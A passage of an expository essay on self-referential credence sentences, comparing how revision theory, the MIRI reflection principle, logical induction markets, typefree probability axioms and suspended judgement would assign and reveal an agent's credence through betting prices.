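The theory is about what sentences mean, so we need a further assumption to get from ranges to bets. Suppose again that Nora trades only when no credence in her range makes the trade a bad one. She will pay nothing for a ticket on L and won't issue one for less than £1. For "heads or L", she will pay up to 50p. An observer can therefore measure both ends of a range. He can also find out which version of the theory describes her by offering a ticket on "L or not L". She will pay nothing for it on the first version and up to £1 on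 the version with sets of functions.

### Credences that never settle

Revision theory keeps the ordinary rules of logic and probability. It too began as a theory of truth. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) explain the method in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*. We start with a guess about which sentences are true, work out which sentences would be true if the guess were right, and use the answer as the next guess. "It is true that 0 = 0" settles as true. The liar sentence keeps switching between true and false, so we conclude that it is paradoxical.

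The simplest way to apply this to L is to set Nora's credence in it to 1 if it was true at the previous stage and to 0 if it was false. If she starts at 0.3, L is true, so her next credence is 1. That makes L false, so her next credence is 0, which makes L true again. Her credence then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

Campbell-Moore discusses a smoother method that builds on work by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. The credence at each stage is the proportion of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. If L is true at the first stage, the sequence continues like this:

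| Stage | Credence in L | Is L true? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.80 | No |
| 7 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.80 | No |

From then on, L is true at four stages out of every five. Each time L is false, the credence drops, but by less than before. After a hundred stages, the credence stays between 0.79 and 0.80.

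The full theory continues beyond all the finite stages, and the stage that follows them has to summarize them. For L, the natural summary is 0.8. But L is false when Nora's credence is exactly 0.8, so the revision continues. Campbell-Moore accepts as a drawback that the approach produces an endless series of interpretations, and that it is hard to justify calling any one of them correct.

The stages are steps in working out a sentence's status, and Nora need not go through them in her head. If she did, and traded as she went, an observer would see her price change although she had learned nothing about the world. With the simplest method, she would alternate between valuing the ticket at £1 and at nothing. Her average price would be 50p whatever the threshold, so it wouldn't measure anything. With the method of proportions, her price would approach 80p.

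Wolff and Folli's players also changed their answers without new information. To test whether L is what makes Nora's answers change, the observer could also ask her repeatedly about rain. If her price for rain stays at 75p while her price for L keeps changing, L is probably the cause.

### Knowing your credence almost exactly

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to give L a single, stable credence while keeping the rules of probability. The result came from a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent language containing arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences.

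They weakened introspection very slightly. Write P(A) for Nora's credence in a sentence A. Their reflection principle is that, for any numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

If her credence in A is 0.7, she is certain that it lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.69999 and 0.70001. She can narrow the range as much as she likes, but the principle never makes her certain of the exact number.

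For L, there are three cases:

- If c is below 0.8, the principle makes her certain that it is, taking a as −1 and b as 0.8. She is then certain of L, so c is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If c is above 0.8, she is certain that it is, and so certain that L is false. Then c is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If c is exactly 0.8, every range that contains it extends a little way on both sides. She is certain that her credence is extremely close to 0.8, but not which side it is on. She can be 80% confident that it is slightly below 0.8 and 20% confident that it isn't. Since L is true exactly when it is below, her credence in L is 0.8, as it should be.

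Alice had no fixed point because her chance of promotion jumped from 1 to 0 at the threshold. The reflection principle also requires a credence of 1 in L if the agent's credence is below 0.8, and a credence of 0 if it is above 0.8. But at exactly 0.8 it allows any credence from 0 to 1, so 0.8 is a fixed point. Christiano and his co-authors used a general fixed-point theorem to prove that one set of credences can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once, but their proof gives no method for calculating them.

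L is in fact false, because 0.8 isn't below 0.8. Nora can't work this out, since she would have to know her credence exactly.

Campbell-Moore points out that these credences badly violate the Gaifman condition, which says that as n grows, Nora's credence that one of the numbers from 0 to n has a property should approach her credence that some number has it. Nora is 80% confident that her credence in L is below 0.8. If it is, it must be below by more than 1/n for some positive whole number n, so she is also 80% confident that there is such an n. But for each particular n, she is certain that her credence is above 0.8 − 1/n. She would therefore pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if any positive whole number fits, but nothing for one worth £1 if any of the first trillion does.

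If Nora trades at her credences, she will buy or issue a ticket on L at 80p, and De Finetti's method will give the right answer. She will also lose money to anyone who knows that her credence is exactly 0.8, because that person will know that L is false and can sell her a ticket for 80p.

### A market that stays near the threshold

Garrabrant and colleagues reach nearly the same answer with credences that a computer can calculate. These credences are prices in a market for unproved sentences, where no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Because a program sets the prices, sentences about them can be written in arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence like L for every day. Let Lₙ be "The price of Lₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches 80 cents as n grows. The same holds for any other threshold between $0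 and $1.

Suppose the market priced these sentences at 70 cents day after day. They would all be true, and a trader who bought one share a day would gain 30 cents each time. If the price were always 90 cents, they would all be false, and a trader who sold one share a day would gain 90 cents each time. The market can prevent both gains only if its prices converge to 80 cents.

Nobody profits once the price is very close to 80 cents, because the theory requires the size of a trader's order to change continuously with the price. Without this rule, a trader who bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at any other price would never lose. Under the rule, she could instead buy a whole share at 79 cents or less, half a share at 79.5 cents, and nothing at 80. She could make the change steeper by buying a whole share at any price up to 79.99 cents, but her order would still shrink towards nothing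 as the price approached 80 cents.

In the long run, the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on. It looks 80% likely to be below. A trader who buys a share for about 80 cents gains 20 cents if the price turns out to be below and loses 80 cents if it doesn't, so her expected profit is

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0 cents

If the price looked 90% likely to be below 80 cents, a trader who bought at 80 cents would expect to gain 10 cents, so traders would buy until the price rose. The proportion of these sentences that are true also keeps returning as close as we like to 80%, though it may not settle there.

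Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a question from a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. She asks how confident you are that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. If you become sure of the claim, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you doubt it, you have a reason to believe it. As ten o'clock approaches, your credence swings back and forth around 80%, until you can't guess what the scanner will show.

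Unlike L, each Lₙ is about a single day. Once that day is over, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the price exactly and find out whether Lₙ was true. Its price then moves to $1 or $0.

The market's introspection is also inexact. It comes to assign a probability near 1 to a price lying in a given range if the price is inside that range by some margin, and the margin shrinks over time. All of this holds only in the long run, and the theory gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

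The market also violates the Gaifman condition. For each number, the market's probability that the number doesn't code a proof of Gödel's sentence G approaches 1, but its probability for G does not. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that this is unavoidable. Its main theorem is about probabilities that treat the whole numbers as fixed and therefore give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define such a probability, then "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. A program generates the market's prices, so a formula of arithmetic can define the values they approach. Those values therefore can't give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1.

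Sentences like L also limit how far an agent should trust its own future beliefs. Suppose Nora learns that tomorrow, after more thought, her credence in some sentence will be above 0.8. It seems reasonable for her to raise her credence to at least 0.8 today. But if the sentence is "Nora's credence in this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.8", what she has learned implies that the sentence is false, so her credence should fall to about 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, explains that the market's current prices satisfy only a weaker form of this trust, in which its later prices aren't known exactly.

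An observer can easily read the market's credence in Lₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues define a credence of 80% to mean that anyone can buy shares from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, at 80 cents. But someone who can calculate the day's price faster or more precisely than the efficient traders can still take the reasoner's money. If they see a price of 79.9999 cents, they can buy a share and gain about 20 cents.

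### Which rules can be written down?

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) start from the rules of probability rather than a particular set of credences, and ask which general principles can be added without causing a contradiction. "Typefree" means that credences can apply to sentences about credences, without a hierarchy.

Cieśliński and colleagues include in their basic system the rule that Nora is certain of whatever one can prove in the system. They leave out the principle that whatever she is certain of is true, since a person can be certain of something false. Having both would lead to a contradiction. Let K be "Nora is not certain of K". If she were certain of K, then by the principle K would be true, and she wouldn't be certain of it. So she isn't certain of K. But this is K itself, which we have now proved, so by the rule she is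 certain of it.

Introspection causes the same trouble. Suppose we add the axiom that if Nora is certain of a sentence, she is certain that she is certain of it. If she were certain of K, she would be certain that she was, and therefore certain that K is false. She can't be certain of both, so she isn't certain of K. We have proved K again, and the rule again makes her certain of it. We also can't add the axiom that whenever she isn't certain of something, she is certain that she isn't.

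The proof uses introspection as an axiom, so Nora is certain of everything that follows from it. If introspection isn't an axiom, she might still know that she is certain whenever she is certain of something. It is also consistent to add the reverse principle, that if she is certain that she is certain of a sentence, then she is certain of it.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that your current credence in a sentence, supposing that your future credence in it will be a, should be a. People have objected that this fails if you expect to take a drug that will convince you that you can fly. Van Fraassen thought the version about present credence was uncontroversial, but Cieśliński and colleagues prove that it contradicts their basic system. If Nora is certain of K, then K is false, so on that supposition her credence in K should be 0, whereas the principle requires 1. The principle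 could avoid this only if she had credence 0 in being certain of K. But then she would be certain of K, and since we could prove this, the rule would make her certain that she is, contradicting that credence of 0.

Cieśliński and colleagues also consider a system that includes the Gaifman condition. The system is consistent, but there is a property for which it proves that some number has the property and also proves, for each individual number, that the number lacks it. They regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the system without the condition. Christiano and his co-authors' credences and Garrabrant and colleagues' market violate the Gaifman condition, so the condition is hard to combine with sentences like L. Campbell-Moore's ranges can satisfy a suitable version of it, but only by giving up some ordinary rules of probability.

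The basic system doesn't determine a credence for L. Cieśliński and colleagues show that it has an interpretation in which every credence is 0 or 1. In that interpretation, L is false if Nora's credence in it is 1 and true if her credence is 0, so she is certain of the wrong answer either way. An observer who saw her pay £1 for a ticket on L could correctly infer that she was certain of L, but he couldn't have predicted from the axioms alone whether she would pay £1 or nothing.

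This is a weakness if we want advice for Nora, but less of one if we want a common starting point, as Cieśliński and colleagues do. People who disagree about L can at least agree on the basic system and argue about what to add.

### Declining to have a number

Bowen agrees with Caie that a rational agent should be able to know her own attitudes, but disagrees that the agent's credences in a sentence and its negation may fail to add up to 1. She points out that his proof assumes Nora's attitude to the sentence is a single number. If it is a range, neither case of the proof applies. Each credence in the range belongs to a probability function that obeys all the usual rules.

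For Bowen, suspending judgement is a definite attitude, different both from never having thought about the question and from having a credence of 1/2, as Nora does in a fair coin landing heads. Bowen represents it by a wide range with one end below 1/2 and the other above, such as 0.2 to 0.7 for a sentence and so 0.3 to 0.8 for its negation. Someone with a range like this can narrow it as she gets evidence, whereas someone whose range is 0 to 1 may be unable to. Bowen still uses 0 to 1 for the sentence about Nora's credence, for simplicity, and considers it a reasonable starting point for someone with no evidence either way.

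One can object that Nora can now easily decide about L. If she has no single credence in L, then it seems false that her credence in L is below 0.8, and she should be certain that L is false. Bowen replies that L is then neither true nor false. But we can avoid this reply with another sentence, L*: "Every credence in Nora's range for L* is below 0.8". If her range is 0 to 1, L* is false. If she knows her range, she can see this and should change her credence to 0. But then every credence in her range is below 0.8, and L* is true.

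Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which range Nora has for L*. One can then construct a sentence about that indeterminacy, to which Bowen responds with a further level of indeterminacy, and so on without end. Theories of the liar sentence face similar series of new paradoxes, so this problem isn't unique to Bowen's answer. But it means that suspending judgement solves the problem for L and not for sentences about a credence or range in general.

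Nick Leonard's *Belief and rational indeterminacy* puts the indeterminacy in what rationality permits, not in Nora's attitudes. She might have a definite credence of 0.3 in L and trade at 30p, and there might be no fact about whether this was a mistake. His proposal therefore helps us judge Nora but doesn't help an observer predict what she will do.

### What an observer would see

Suppose an observer offers Nora tickets on L, and then on a similar sentence with a threshold of 0.3. The theories predict different prices if she trades at her credence when she has a single credence, and cautiously when she has a range.

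| Theory | Credence in L | Prices for a ticket on L | With a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke-style ranges | 0 to 1 | Buys at nothing, sells at £1 | The same |
| Revision, simplest method | 1 and 0 in turn | £1 and nothing in turn | The same |
| Revision by proportions | Approaches 0.8 | Swings that narrow towards 80p | Swings that narrow towards 30p |
| Reflection principle | 0.8 | 80p | 30p |
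| Logical induction | Approaches 0.8 | Approaches 80p | Approaches 30p |
| Type-free axioms | Not determined | No prediction | No prediction |
| Suspended judgement | 0 to 1 | Refuses any price between nothing and £1 | The same |
| Rational indeterminacy | Not determined | No prediction | No prediction |

A gap between nothing and £1 is the hardest result to interpret, because Nora would set the same prices for D, "Nora never buys a unit bet on D at a positive price", although she is certain of D. Free tickets would help to distinguish this certainty from a credence range of 0 to 1. She prefers a free ticket on D even to a 99% chance of the same prize. If her range for L is 0 to 1, she has no such clear preference for a ticket on L, because neither option is better on every credence in the range.

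A steady price of 80p seems to be much better evidence of a credence, unless Nora says 80p because she has just read a sentence with 0.8 in it. The observer could check this by offering her a ticket on the sentence "Nora's credence in rain is below 0.8". Her credence in rain is 0.75, so if she knows this, she should pay up to £1 for it. If she offers 80p for this ticket as well, her price for L probably came from the number on the ticket.
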